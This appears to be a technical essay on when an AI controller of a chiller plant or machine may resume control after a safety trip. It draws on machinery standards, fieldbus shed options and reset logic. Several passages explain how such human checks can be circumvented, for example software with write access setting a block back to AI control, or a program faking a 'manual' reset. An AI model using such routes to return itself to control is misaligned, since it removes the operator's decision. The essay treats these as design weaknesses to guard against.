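# Manual re-engagement of an AI controller after a safety trip

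## Safety trips, safe states and fallback controllers

Manual re-engagement means that after a safety system takes control away from an automatic controller, the controller stays out of service until a person deliberately gives control back. The alternative is automatic return, in which the system restores the controller once conditions look normal. Engineers have long had to choose between the two for ordinary machinery. They now face the same choice for AI controllers, whose decisions come from a learned model, because researchers and companies have begun to connect them to real buildings and factories.

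A safety trip is an automatic action that removes control or stops equipment because a measurement has crossed a safety limit or the system has detected a fault. Its effect depends on the surrounding plant. A chiller plant, which makes the cold water for a large building's air conditioning, is a convenient example because it has all the relevant layers and AI controllers have already run such plants.

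### The layers of a chiller plant

Chilled water circulates through the building and absorbs heat from the air. Large refrigeration machines called chillers cool the water again and move the heat into a second water loop, and cooling towers release that heat outdoors. Big plants have several chillers, towers and pumps, partly so that cooling continues if one fails.

The equipment controllers are the lowest level of the control system. Each one measures a quantity and adjusts a machine to hold it at a target, called the setpoint. For example, a chiller's controller might hold the water leaving the chiller at 44°F. A rule-based program above them, the Sequence of Operations, switches machines on and off and supplies the setpoints. Engineers write its rules from experience and basic physics. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) explain in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement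 Learning* that such rules rarely come near the best possible efficiency because the setpoints combine in a huge number of ways, and the best combination changes with the weather, the load and the condition of the equipment.

An AI controller can choose the setpoints instead. Luo and colleagues, of DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane, used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its actions how to earn the most reward (here, the lowest energy use). Every five minutes their program proposed twelve values, such as chiller temperatures, pump flows and the number of towers to run. It did not directly control any valves or compressors. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes the same arrangement on the heating network of a research factory. The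 learned controller overwrites the rule-based choices, while the local control underneath still runs the pumps and valves. A plant set up this way can therefore lose its AI controller and keep all the control below it.

Some designs give the learned model more direct control of the equipment. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel cooling system in which a learned controller chooses valve positions directly. Before each command reaches the valve, fixed logic limits the movement to ten percentage points per five-minute cycle. So far the system has run only in shadow mode, logging its recommendations without carrying them out. Ali and colleagues note that learned controllers for heating and cooling are rarely used outside simulation.

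The last layer is protection, which can overrule all the others. Much of a chiller's protection is in its control panel, which stops the compressor when a pressure or temperature goes outside its limits. York's *Safety shutdown messages*, from one chiller's manual, lists the conditions. The panel is independent of the AI controller and the Sequence of Operations, but not of the chiller's own controls, so manufacturers may add a device that doesn't depend on the panel's software. On another York model, a mechanical switch stops the machine if the refrigerant leaving the compressor reaches 405 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure).

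Chemical and oil plants take the separation further by using a safety instrumented system with its own sensors, logic and valves. According to IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the international standard for that industry, the system's purpose is to achieve or maintain a safe state of the process. *Safety Life Cycle per IEC / ISA 61511* (Goteti, 2020), a set of Honeywell training slides, illustrates the layers of protection with a pressure vessel that can bear 5 bar. The control loop holds the pressure at 3 bar. An alarm alerts the operator at 3.5 bar, the safety system shuts the inlet valve at 3.75 bar, and a mechanical relief valve opens at 4 bar.

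Goteti also gives a numerical example. Suppose the control loop fails once in ten years, and the trip and the relief valve each fail one time in a hundred when needed. If there is a source of ignition at every rupture, the expected rate of explosions is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 per year, or one in 100,000 years. The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. If the control loop and the trip shared a pressure transmitter, a failure of that transmitter would leave only the relief valve.

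Developers usually train safety into an AI controller by subtracting reward whenever it breaks a limit. These penalties cannot replace the extra safety layers because, as *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of the field, points out, they give no hard guarantee at each decision. Similarly, Luo and colleagues could guarantee that their program never proposed a forbidden setpoint, but they could only predict, with some risk of error, whether a permitted one would push a temperature over its limit some minutes later.

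### What sets off a trip

The simplest trigger is a measurement crossing a limit. York's chiller stops when the pressure in its evaporator, where the refrigerant takes heat out of the water, falls to 25.0 psig. In Lademann and colleagues' system, the rule-based controller takes over in production mode if the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank goes outside 45 to 85°C.

A limit can also involve time. York's panel counts the seconds that the refrigerant is below a threshold and shuts the chiller down when the count exceeds an allowance, to stop water from freezing inside it. The allowance in seconds is 4053.7 divided by the number of degrees Fahrenheit below the threshold. With a threshold of 34°F, the panel shuts the chiller down after about 34 minutes if the refrigerant is at 32°F, and after less than seven minutes if it is at 24°F.

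A failed sensor is harder to detect, because it may go on sending plausible numbers. York's panel checks two instruments that should agree by converting the evaporator pressure into the corresponding refrigerant temperature and subtracting that from the temperature of the water leaving the chiller. The chiller stops if the difference stays outside the range of −2.5 to +25°F for ten continuous minutes. Goteti's specification for the pressure vessel allows time for a repair when the transmitter fails, and the valve shuts only if a timer runs out first.

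Lost communication matters most when setpoints come from a distant computer, as they often do with AI control. Yokogawa's *A5.15 manual fallback, A5.16 auto fallback, A5.17 mode shedding upon computer failure*, part of the manual for a field instrument with a built-in control loop, describes the standard remedy. The supervising computer must renew its setpoint within a configured time. If it doesn't, the loop marks the setpoint as bad and drops to a lower mode, such as one that holds a setpoint the user entered locally.

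The remaining trigger is a controller that produces no valid output. In the cooling system of Luo and colleagues, the program generated up to 100,000 candidate actions at each step and discarded those it predicted would break a limit. Sometimes no actions were left, because of a software bug or contradictory limits, and control returned to the Sequence of Operations.

### Safe states

A trip should leave the plant in a safe state, a condition in which the hazard concerned is absent or under control. The standard defines this only as "State of the process when safety is achieved", as quoted in a glossary by the equipment maker Schneider Electric, so engineers must work out the safe state for each hazard. Instrumentation Tools' *What is Safe state?* notes that some processes are safe only while they keep running, and others have to pass through several intermediate states before the final one.

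When a chiller stops because its refrigerant is too cold, for example, water standing in the evaporator could freeze and damage it. The chiller manual page *Shutdown Sequence* therefore describes a procedure in which the chilled-water pump keeps running until the water has warmed to 5°F above its control point. Trane's *RTAC RTHD Low Evaporator Temperature Unit Off* describes a similar precaution. The compressor is off but the pump is on, so a person who cut all power as a precaution would remove the protection against freezing.

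A fallback mode can itself be unsafe. The trade magazine Control describes a fired heater whose temperature reading went off the top of its scale. By default, the control loop switched to manual mode and held its last output, which supplied enough fuel to keep the temperature rising. In the rush of a start-up, nobody noticed the mode change, and the heater nearly burnt out. Holding the last output would have been harmless on a loop where a steady output keeps conditions steady.

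### Shutdown trips and fallback trips

Some safety trips stop the equipment, while others only switch it to a different controller. The consequences of waiting for a person to re-engage the AI controller differ greatly between the two cases.

A shutdown trip stops the equipment. One York chiller trips when the pressure in its condenser, where the refrigerant gives up its heat, rises above 180 psig. The compressor stops, and the chiller makes no more cold water until someone restarts it. If a spare chiller is available to take over, people in the building may not notice. Otherwise the rooms begin to warm, and the loss grows with each hour the restart is delayed.

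A fallback trip transfers control from the AI controller to the fallback controller, the simpler, trusted controller that runs the plant when the AI controller is out. In a chiller plant, the fallback controller is the Sequence of Operations. The same chillers keep cooling the building, but with different setpoints. The owner loses the AI controller's advantage, which Luo and colleagues measured at about 9% of the plant's energy use at one site and 13% at the other. They also found that the advantage was smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the machines run near full capacity and leave less to optimise. The owner therefore loses comparatively little from a fallback trip on a hot afternoon, which is the worst time for a shutdown trip.

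A trip to the fallback controller does little harm only if that controller is ready and the transfer is smooth. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an earlier DeepMind system in Google's data centres. It lists smooth transfer among the system's safety mechanisms, because an abrupt jump between sets of targets can itself disturb the plant. Gamble and Gao also kept the AI controller within a narrower operating range than it might have used, accepting smaller savings.

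Both kinds of trip can happen at once, but either can also happen alone. A chiller may shut down on high pressure while the AI controller keeps adjusting setpoints for the other two chillers, or the AI controller may drop out while every machine runs normally. Restarting the chiller and re-engaging the AI controller are therefore separate decisions, and different people may make them.

### Spurious trips

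Many trips occur without a real hazard. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) defines a spurious trip as the activation of a safety function when there is no demand for it. The typical cause is a fault that makes the system trip unnecessarily, such as a transmitter that reads high. Ye also counts trips that happen because designers set the system to trip whenever it detects a fault in its own sensors.

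How often they happen depends on how the sensors vote. Take a sensor that gives a false alarm once in ten years. Alone, it causes one spurious trip in ten years. If designers add a second sensor and let either one trip the plant, a real hazard is less likely to slip through, but the spurious rate doubles to one in five years. With three sensors, of which two must agree, Ye's formula for the rate is

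6(1 − β)²λ²T + βλ

where λ is the false-alarm rate of one sensor, T is the average time that a faulty sensor stays out of order, and β is the share of faults that strike all the sensors together. If β is one in ten and a repair takes a day, the result is about one spurious trip in a hundred years. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, the shared faults. Two sensors seldom fail separately on the same day, whereas one bad calibration procedure can mislead all three.

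Spurious trips cause harm beyond lost production. Ye warns that operators who see repeated trips with nothing wrong lose trust in the safety function and may bypass it. Each trip also requires an investigation and a restart, during which people can make new mistakes. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, add that spurious trips can stress equipment and create hazards during restoration. For such reasons, the process-industry standard requires designers to state a maximum spurious trip rate for each safety function.

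AI controllers can also trip spuriously because their limits are set wrongly, which sensor voting does not prevent. The limits on Luo and colleagues' program, 59 on actions and 24 on measurements, came from facility managers who had never before had to write down everything they would object to. Some limits were too tight, and the rule-based controller broke them as well. Others conflicted, leaving no allowed action, so the program gave up control even though nothing was wrong with the plant. People who understood the building had to correct the list.

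### After the trigger clears

Once the cause of a trip has cleared, some existing equipment resumes automatically and some waits for an operator. After York's low-pressure shutdown, the chiller stays off until the evaporator pressure has recovered from 25.0 to 25.1 psi and an operator has pressed a button marked Clear Faults. York's mechanical high-pressure switch allows an automatic restart once the pressure has dropped below 330 psig, unless the chiller has exceeded its limits three times in 90 minutes, in which case it locks out. In the factory heating network of Lademann and colleagues, the AI controller resumes by itself as soon as the temperature is back in its band. Yokogawa lets whoever configures the loop choose between two versions of each fallback mode, "normal return", which keeps the computer's control as the target mode, and "no return", which cancels it.

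None of these arrangements is obviously a mistake, but they cannot all be right for the same plant. Who or what should return control to the AI controller once the trigger has cleared?

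## Reset, restart and re-engagement as three separate acts

Returning a plant to AI control after a shutdown trip takes three separate acts: releasing the trip, starting the equipment and giving control back to the AI controller. A rule that requires a person for one of these acts does not necessarily require a person for the others, so calling all three "resetting the plant" can be misleading.

### Definitions

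A latch is the logic or hardware that holds the tripped state after its trigger has cleared. Omron's *What is a manual reset?* describes the latch in a light curtain, a row of light beams that guards a dangerous machine. When a hand breaks a beam, the curtain switches off its control outputs and the machine is no longer allowed to run. With the latch selected, the outputs stay off even after every beam is clear, until the curtain receives a reset signal.

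A reset releases the latch and permits a restart, but machinery standards forbid it from starting motion by itself. A restart is the separate command that starts the stopped equipment again.

Whether reset and restart are separate in practice depends on the wiring. If a start command is still present when the outputs come back on, pressing the reset button will set the machine moving. Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards*, which covers an emergency-stop function for safety controllers, therefore warns that a further start command may be necessary after the reset. The engineer has to use the risk analysis and the path of the reset signal to decide whether one is needed.

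Re-engagement returns control to the AI controller. It changes only the source of the setpoints, so no equipment has to start or stop. It counts as automatic return if the system does it without human action once set conditions are met. These conditions can be as simple as a temperature returning to its band, as in the factory heating network of Lademann and colleagues, or as elaborate as a switching rule with a formal proof of safety.

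Any of the three acts may also depend on a permissive, a condition that the system checks before it accepts the command. The operator must still give the command once the condition is met. After York's low-pressure shutdown, for example, the evaporator pressure must recover before the operator can reset the system by pressing Clear Faults.

### The states and who may change them

A plant with one chiller can be in four states, with six transitions between them:

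| From | To | Act or event | Who or what may cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running under AI control | Tripped and latched | Shutdown trip | The safety system, or a person at an emergency stop |
| Running under AI control | Running under the fallback controller | Fallback trip, or switching the AI controller off | The system trips it; a person switches it off |
| Running under the fallback controller | Tripped and latched | Shutdown trip | The safety system, or a person at an emergency stop |
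| Tripped and latched | Reset but still stopped | Reset | Only a person if the trip is a lockout; otherwise either |
| Reset but still stopped | Running under the fallback controller | Restart | Either, depending on the design |
| Running under the fallback controller | Running under AI control | Re-engagement | A person, or the system if the design has automatic return |

Some equipment changes the rule for a transition during operation. York's mechanical high-pressure switch, for example, allows automatic recovery until repeated trips cause a lockout, which only a person can end.

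A stopped chiller cannot be switched directly to AI control. It first runs for a while under the fallback controller, which shows whether the machine itself is working properly. If a designer added a direct switch, a single command would both start the chiller and change which controller chooses its setpoints. If something went wrong soon afterward, the operator would have to work out which of the two changes caused it.

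After a fallback trip, re-engagement is the only act needed. The equipment doesn't need a reset or a restart because nothing stopped. A rule about manual reset, written for machines that stop, therefore doesn't settle whether an AI controller may re-engage automatically.

In a plant with several chillers, the control system must record each machine's state separately from the AI controller's, since either can trip alone.

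### Acts that are easy to confuse with them

Acknowledging an alarm usually only records that an operator has noticed it. OPC Foundation's *3.1 Terms and definitions*, part of a standard for exchanging data between industrial systems, defines acknowledgement as an action that "confirms recognition of an Alarm". It doesn't show that the cause has gone, and the alarm-management standard from IEC (2022) treats "acknowledged" and "return-to-normal" as separate stages. NI's *Fieldbus Parameters (in alphabetical order)*, a reference list for networked instruments, includes a setting that makes an instrument acknowledge its own alarms, so an operator may not be involved.

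Alarms can also latch. OPC Foundation's *3.1.13 LatchingAlarm* describes an alarm that stays on after the process has returned to normal, until an operator resets it. That reset clears the alarm but has no effect on a stopped compressor unless the designer has connected the two.

An operator facing repeated spurious trips can get a chiller running with either a reset or a bypass. After a reset the protection is still on, and the machine will trip again if the trigger comes back. Bypassing a safety function switches the protection off, so the equipment can run even if the trigger is present. Instrument manuals also use "bypass" in an unrelated sense. In NI's list, it means skipping the control calculation and passing the setpoint straight to the output.

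Overriding a command changes one value while the controller keeps control of everything else. For example, an operator might hold one chiller's water at 44°F for an afternoon while the AI controller goes on choosing the other setpoints. When the operator releases that value, the AI controller resumes setting it. This is not re-engagement, because the AI controller was never disengaged from the plant. The control-loop instruction in Rockwell Automation's *Process Proportional + Integral + Derivative (PPID)* allows for such overrides by treating them as a source of setpoints separate from the program, the operator and external systems.

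Re-engaging an AI controller takes one decision after each trip, and the controller then acts without further approval. Approving its actions one by one is much more work. Luo and colleagues' program proposed new setpoints every five minutes, so an operator who approved each set would make 288 decisions a day. CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency, distinguishes a switch that turns an AI component on or off from an expert review of its decisions before the system carries them out. The pattern also includes a guard, or permissive, that lets the component start only under predefined conditions. Switching off can be much simpler than switching on. In Baidu's autonomous minibus, one of CSIRO's examples, the staff member on board takes over by braking.

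### Hard cases

When power returns after an outage, the trigger clears before anyone has made a decision. If the chiller starts, that is an automatic restart. If the AI controller also begins to send setpoints, that is automatic return, which a designer who thought only about the compressor may not have intended. Schneider Electric's emergency-stop function has a setting that holds its output off after the safety controller powers up, until someone resets it. For ordinary instruments, NI says the output immediately after a device restart can be either a preset failure value or the value in memory, which may no longer suit the plant.

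A guard door is harder to classify because a person closes it. Closing it still isn't a reset, since the person may only want the door out of the way and may not have checked whether a colleague is inside. If the trip latches, closing the door only clears the trigger, as clearing the beams does on Omron's light curtain, and the machine still needs a separate reset. If the trip doesn't latch, closing the door restores permission to run. Omron makes manual reset selectable, so both kinds of installation exist.

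An emergency-stop button stays pressed in until someone twists it out. The twist is deliberate, but it shows only that the person no longer wants to hold the stop. Schneider Electric's S_AutoReset parameter lets the engineer choose whether the emergency-stop function then waits for a separate reset or resets when the button is released. The second option is called automatic even though a person released the button by hand. "Automatic reset" in a manual may therefore mean that no separate reset command is needed, rather than that no person is present.

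Sometimes an operator resets and restarts the plant but leaves the AI controller off. The plant then runs under the fallback controller and can do so indefinitely. This may be a sensible decision or an oversight, and nothing in the building will show which, because the cooling works either way. Fieldbus instruments have a "normal mode" field where an operator can record how a control loop usually runs. NI notes that the instrument doesn't act on this field, but a display could compare it with the present mode and show that the AI controller is still off.

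### The shed option

The same question arises when a network link fails and then comes back, and process engineers answer it with a single parameter. A fieldbus is a digital network that connects a plant's sensors, valves and computers. Its devices run function blocks, which are small standard programs that each do one job. A PID block (named for the proportional, integral and derivative terms of its formula) acts as an equipment controller, and its output might be a valve position.

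Rosemount's *Foundation Fieldbus Blocks* (2000) lists the modes of a control block. In Manual, the operator sets the output. In Auto, the operator enters the setpoint and the block calculates the output. In Remote Cascade, a host computer supplies the setpoint. An AI controller that sends setpoints over a fieldbus replaces this host computer.

Each block stores a target mode, the mode it should go to, and an actual mode, the mode it is in. The two can differ because the actual mode also depends on present conditions. For example, a block with Remote Cascade as its target can't follow a remote setpoint that has stopped arriving.

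The shed option, SHED_OPT, determines which mode the block drops ("sheds") to when the host computer stops communicating, and whether the block later returns to its earlier mode. Yokogawa's manual lists eight settings. They consist of four rules for choosing the lower mode, each with a "normal return" version that leaves the target mode unchanged and a "no return" version that changes it.

Suppose an AI controller sends a water-temperature setpoint every five minutes, the block allows ten minutes of silence, and the engineer has chosen to shed to Auto:

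| Time | Event | Shed to Auto, normal return | Shed to Auto, no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | A new setpoint arrives | Target and actual mode are Remote Cascade | Target and actual mode are Remote Cascade |
| 10:02 | The network link fails | No change; the block holds the 10:00 setpoint | No change; the block holds the 10:00 setpoint |
| 10:10 | The allowed time runs out | Actual mode becomes Auto; target stays Remote Cascade | Actual mode and target both become Auto |
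| 10:30 | The link recovers and setpoints arrive again | Actual mode becomes Remote Cascade: automatic return | The block stays in Auto and ignores the new setpoints |
| 11:15 | An operator sets the target to Remote Cascade | No effect; it is already the target | Actual mode becomes Remote Cascade: manual re-engagement |

The valve works throughout, so this is a fallback trip. Under no return, the changed target serves as the latch, and changing it back re-engages the AI controller. Either way, the handover back must be smooth, so the block reports its working setpoint to the host computer, and the AI controller can start from that value instead of jumping to its own.

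A time limit that is too short causes a different problem under each return setting. *PID Function Block*, a troubleshooting page from an instrument manual, lists a shed timer set too low as one reason a block drops out of Remote Cascade. If the limit in the example were one minute, the block would shed after every setpoint. Under normal return, it would follow the AI controller for one minute in every five and its own setpoint for the other four, and the switching could disturb the plant. Under no return, it would drop out once and stay out until somebody noticed.

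Each block has its own shed option, but an AI controller may choose many setpoints together. If some blocks have normal return and others have no return, a brief network failure leaves the plant partly under AI control. The AI controller may then choose pump flows to suit chiller temperatures it no longer sets. To prevent this, the engineer would have to give all the blocks the same shed option, or treat the loss of one as the loss of all.

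The engineer may have to make this choice. ABB's *JDF300 Field Indicator* lists a shed option left at zero, meaning uninitialised, among the reasons why a block won't leave its out-of-service mode. Newer equipment can let the engineer choose separately for different faults. Rockwell Automation's *PPID shed settings* lists a separate box labelled "Latch shed action until reset" for a failed output, a failed measurement, a failed setpoint and an interlock trip. An engineer could let a loop recover by itself from a missing setpoint but hold it in fallback after an interlock trip, when the plant may have been in danger.

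The shed option has two limits as a safeguard for AI control. The timer responds only to setpoints that are missing or that the host computer has marked as bad, so a harmful setpoint that arrives on time with a good status won't trigger it. And although the "no return" setting stops the block from returning to Remote Cascade by itself, it doesn't ensure that a person makes the decision. Other devices can write the target mode over the network. NI's instrument has a parameter for access privileges but relies on the host software to enforce them. A program with write access could set the target back to Remote Cascade the moment the link recovered, and the block would accept the change just as it would from an operator.

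## How machinery standards define a deliberate reset

Machinery standards set stricter requirements for resets than a fieldbus block does for mode changes, because a machine that starts at the wrong moment can crush someone. They specify the reset device, how a person operates it and where it is installed.

The central standard is ISO 13849-1, which covers the parts of a machine's control system that carry out safety functions. Its fourth edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), replaced the 2015 edition, and European countries had until May 2026 to withdraw conflicting national standards. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a summary from Germany's statutory accident insurers, says the standard applies to safety functions that act more than once a year. For functions that act less often, as in much of the process industry, it refers designers to the IEC 61508 family of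 standards.

Under the 2015 wording of ISO 13849-1, a stop must last until the conditions for a safe restart exist. A person has to confirm the end of the stop with a manual reset only if the risk assessment, the designer's analysis of what could injure someone and how badly, indicates a need for it. A manual reset might be unnecessary where a light curtain is so close to a press that nobody fits between them.

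### The conditions for a manual reset

*Safety Software Technical Specification Part 1* (2023), from PLCopen, an industry association that standardises programs for machine controllers, lists six conditions for a manual reset from the 2015 edition. The first is that the reset needs a separate, manually operated device within the safety-related part of the control system, so a command from a supervising computer is not a manual reset.

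The control system may accept the reset only if all safety functions and safeguards are working. Under IEC 61496-1, the standard for light curtains, nobody should be able to reset the curtain while something blocks the beams. PLCopen's button program can also ignore the button until a reset is the only condition left to meet. An early press then has no effect, and the operator has to press again when the beams are clear.

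The reset also must not cause motion or a hazard by itself. It only allows the control system to accept a separate start command, so an operator who resets too soon can still notice the mistake before anything moves.

The remaining conditions are that the reset is a deliberate action and that the system accepts it only when the person releases the button.

The reset must also be reliable enough not to weaken the safety function it belongs to. ISO 13849-1 grades reliability in performance levels from a (lowest) to e (highest). If a single fault in the reset circuit can cancel a stop triggered by a level d light curtain, the people in front of the machine don't have level d protection.

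The 2023 edition moved the manual reset from clause 5.2.2 to 5.2.2.3, according to a comparison by IBF, a machine safety company. DGUV treats the requirements as familiar and reports one clarification, that the control system must monitor a change in the reset signal to prevent foreseeable misuse. For each safety function, designers must now also write down the conditions that permit a restart.

### Why the release of the button matters

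A push button sends a signal that is on while someone presses it. If a program cancelled the trip whenever that signal was on, an operator tired of walking to the button could tape it down. Every later trip would then clear automatically as soon as its trigger cleared, and nothing on the control panel would show that the reset was no longer manual.

Programs avoid this by responding to a change in the signal, called an edge. Pressing the button produces a rising edge, and releasing it produces a falling edge. A button that is taped down or jammed in the pressed position never produces a falling edge, so it cannot reset a system that requires one.

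A taped-down button produces no new edges, rising or falling. Requiring a falling edge also protects against certain electrical faults. If a damaged cable puts a lasting voltage on the button's wire, the controller detects a rising edge, as if someone had pressed the button, but no falling edge.

A reset that acts on the button's release can still happen by accident. If the button has been taped down and the tape comes off an hour later, the button springs back and produces a falling edge that nobody intended. PLCopen's button program therefore requires the signal to go on and off again within set time limits, by default between 350 milliseconds and two seconds. The program ignores a shorter press and reports an error for a longer one.

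The table compares four designs after a light curtain has tripped and its beams are clear again:

| Event | Reset whenever the signal is on | Reset on the press | Reset on the release | Press of 0.35 to 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An operator presses the button for one second | Resets | Resets | Resets | Resets |
| The button was already taped down before the trip | Resets by itself | No reset | No reset | No reset |
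| The tape then comes off | Already reset | No reset | Resets by itself | No reset |
| A cable fault puts a lasting voltage on the wire | Resets by itself | Resets by itself | No reset | No reset |
| Interference switches the signal on for 0.15 seconds | Resets by itself | Resets by itself | Resets by itself | No reset |

Manufacturers had trouble over whether a reset should take effect when the button is pressed (the rising edge) or released (the falling edge). PLCopen's first specification followed a 1996 standard and used the rising edge, but ISO 13849-1 later called for the release. German accident insurers and inspection bodies judged the two equally safe, but some assessors disagreed, and a few installations failed approval as a result. Phoenix Contact, a maker of industrial controls, reads the standard as requiring a falling edge, though the company's *SF_Reset* (2018) describes a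 function block that lets the designer choose. ABB's *AC500-S safety user manual* notes that a rising edge has "the same quality".

DGUV interprets the 2023 edition as allowing a reset on either edge of the signal. This seems reasonable, because the misuse people actually attempt is holding the button down, and triggering on either edge prevents this from working. Designers can handle the cable fault in other ways. For example, PLCopen's safety blocks report an error if the reset signal is already on when they begin to wait for it.

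None of these checks can detect whether a person pressed the button, because a program could pass them all by switching the signal on for exactly one second. PLCopen's safety blocks even accept an ordinary signal at the reset input, unless the machine's safety requirements call for a safety-rated one. Phoenix Contact's *Fault avoidance* therefore tells engineers to connect that input only to a manual reset device. If they also let the plant's ordinary software write to it, perhaps so a remote operator can clear nuisance trips, the software can perform the "manual" reset without anyone there.

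### Where the button stands

ISO 13849-1 requires the reset button to be outside the danger zone, in a safe position with a good view for checking that nobody is inside. Otherwise, someone could release the stop from within reach of the machine, while still in danger, or from around a corner, without seeing a colleague in the zone.

In large installations, an operator often cannot see every area from one position. The far side of a conveyor may be hidden, for example. The standard calls for a special procedure in such cases and offers a second reset device inside the zone as one solution. Fortress Safety, which sells such equipment, describes how this works in *What is the correct way to restart machinery safely*. The operator goes to the hidden area, checks that it is empty and presses an acknowledgement button there, then leaves and presses the reset button outside. The controller accepts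 the reset only if the operator presses both buttons in the right order and within a set time.

The time limit is necessary because the check goes out of date. A colleague may walk in while the operator is walking out, and the light curtain can't reveal this because the operator also interrupts its beams on the way out. Without a limit, one press in the morning would still count in the afternoon. A limit of thirty seconds gives a colleague at most half a minute to enter unseen.

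Two people can accidentally defeat the procedure if one presses the inner button and the other resets from outside before the first has left. Fortress Safety suggests replacing the buttons with badge readers, so that the system can require the same badge at both points. Designers can also fit sloping surfaces where people might otherwise stand out of sight, or install sensors that detect anyone inside. The company warns that sensors may be too expensive or unworkable in large or dusty areas.

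A person who resets a machine over a network can't see the danger zone. DGUV reports that the 2023 edition limits remote access by default so that it can't endanger someone who is in the zone unnoticed.

### Emergency stops and power cuts

Only a person may end an emergency stop, whatever the risk assessment concludes about the other safeguards. *ISO13850*, a guide by the switch manufacturer IDEC, quotes the international standard on emergency stops as requiring a reset "by intentional human action". The person has to release the same device that someone pressed. The machine's instructions must also tell users to inspect the machine and find the reason for the stop before releasing the button. Checking that the danger zone is empty is not enough, because whatever made someone press the button may still be present.

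IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, also treats the reset and the start as separate actions. Under the standard, as quoted by ABB, the reset "shall not restart the machinery but only permit restarting".

IDEC points out that ISO 13850 does not require measures to prevent an unintended reset. This is a problem when several people work inside a machine, because one who finishes first may release the emergency stop button while others are still inside. IDEC recommends a button that takes padlocks. Each worker hangs a personal padlock on the pressed button and keeps the key, so nobody can release the button until the last worker has come out. Key-release buttons used to serve this purpose, but the standard now discourages them because a key left in the button can injure the hand of someone who hits it in an emergency.

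A power cut can stop a machine without any safeguard acting, and the machine may be dangerous if it restarts by itself when the power returns. ISO 12100, the general standard on designing machines for safety, requires designers to prevent such a restart if it could create a hazard. One of its examples is a self-maintained relay, an electrically operated switch whose coil receives current through the switch's own contact. The contact opens when the power fails and stays open when the power returns, because no current can reach the coil until somebody presses the start button.

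### When a machine may restart by itself

ABB quotes the ISO 13849-1 rule for automatic restart as "A restart shall take place automatically only if a hazardous situation cannot exist." A low probability of harm doesn't meet this condition, and neither does a sensor's return to normal. Clear beams in a light curtain prove only that nothing is in the plane of the beams, and someone could still be standing beyond them, depending on the layout of the machine.

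For industrial robots, designers also have to follow ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. ISO (2025) lists separate clauses for normal, operational and emergency stops. IBF explains that the normal stop should reduce misuse of the emergency stop, so a routine pause no longer ends with an emergency-stop reset. IBF also reports changes to the rules on start interlocks, restart interlocks and resets, so the reset logic of an older robot cell may not match the current edition.

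General machinery standards limit when a robot's safety stop may clear by itself. ISO 13850 requires a human act to clear an emergency stop. A stop triggered by a light curtain may clear by itself only if it passes the test in ISO 13849-1, and in many robot cells it can't.

### A robot cell with room behind the light curtain

For example, a robot might stack boxes inside a fence with one opening. A light curtain covers the opening, and a worker has enough room to stand behind the curtain. The safety controller runs SF_ESPE, PLCopen's block for light curtains, whose output permits the robot to move.

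The block has the same two settings as an emergency-stop function. S_AutoReset here applies once the beams are clear again, and S_StartReset applies when the safety controller starts up. Both are manual by default, so the output stays off until someone resets the block.

A worker walks through the light curtain to straighten a box, which breaks the beams and switches the output off. PLCopen notes that the safety controller must be able to register interruptions as short as 80 milliseconds, so even a quick step through the opening is detected. Two seconds later the worker is past the curtain and the beams are clear. If S_AutoReset is set to automatic, the output comes back on with the worker next to the robot.

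Now suppose that S_AutoReset is set to manual, but at 10:16 the power fails for a moment while the worker is still inside. The block starts afresh when the power returns. It has no memory of the interruption at 10:15, and the beams are clear. Whether the output comes on now depends entirely on S_StartReset. The four combinations give these results:

| S_StartReset | S_AutoReset | Worker inside, beams clear | Power returns with the worker inside |
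|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Manual | Output stays off | Output stays off |
| Automatic | Manual | Output stays off | Output comes on |
| Manual | Automatic | Output comes on | Output stays off |
| Automatic | Automatic | Output comes on | Output comes on |

The only acceptable setting for this cell is manual start-up with manual restart. Automatic start-up with manual restart is the wrong setting most likely to go unnoticed, because the cell behaves correctly in any test that doesn't include a power cut.

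With both settings on manual, the worker finishes, presses the acknowledgement button in any hidden area, walks out and presses the reset button. The output comes on, but the robot should still wait for a start command. Whether it does depends on the next block in the chain. Unless the engineer changes the default setting, ABB's output block ignores a start signal that has been on throughout the stop, so the signal has to go off and come on again. The block also reports an error if the reset and start signals arrive at the same instant, which would happen if a programmer had connected one button to both inputs.

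The designer could make automatic return of the output acceptable by changing the cell. For example, the designer could move the curtain so close to the robot's enclosure that nobody fits behind it, or cover the whole floor behind the curtain with a pressure-sensitive mat, which keeps the output off for as long as someone stands there. The mat also deals with the power cut, because it detects the worker again when the power returns and the controller doesn't need to store anything. Phoenix Contact's *Functional description* allows for such solutions by permitting engineers to switch off the block's own restart inhibit if restarting can't lead to a hazard, or if a suitable inhibit exists elsewhere.

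### Changing the operating mode

Re-engaging an AI controller is more like changing a machine's operating mode than resetting it. Many machines have a selector switch for modes such as manual, semi-automatic and automatic. IEC 60204-1 requires that selecting a mode doesn't start the machine by itself, so the operator also has to use the start control.

When someone turns a mode selector switch, PLCopen's block for mode selectors deselects the old mode and selects nothing until the operator confirms the new one with a separate signal. If two positions appear to be on at once, perhaps because of a short circuit between cables, the block reports an error and selects neither. An engineer can set the block to accept changes without confirmation, but must first make sure that this can't create a hazard when the controller starts up.

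An engineer could give a chiller plant a selector with one position for the fallback controller and one for the AI controller. The only change the block would need is to keep the fallback controller active until the operator confirms the switch. Having no mode selected for a few seconds does little harm on a stopped machine, but a running chiller plant needs setpoints all the time.

According to DGUV, the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 treats mode selection as a safety function if it enables or disables other safety functions. Switching to an AI controller wouldn't meet that description if every limit and trip stayed the same in both modes. But if the engineer turned off a trip during AI control, for example because the AI controller kept setting it off, mode selection would be a safety function and the selector would need its own performance level. DGUV adds that the edition's section on safety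 software contains no specific requirements for software that uses AI.

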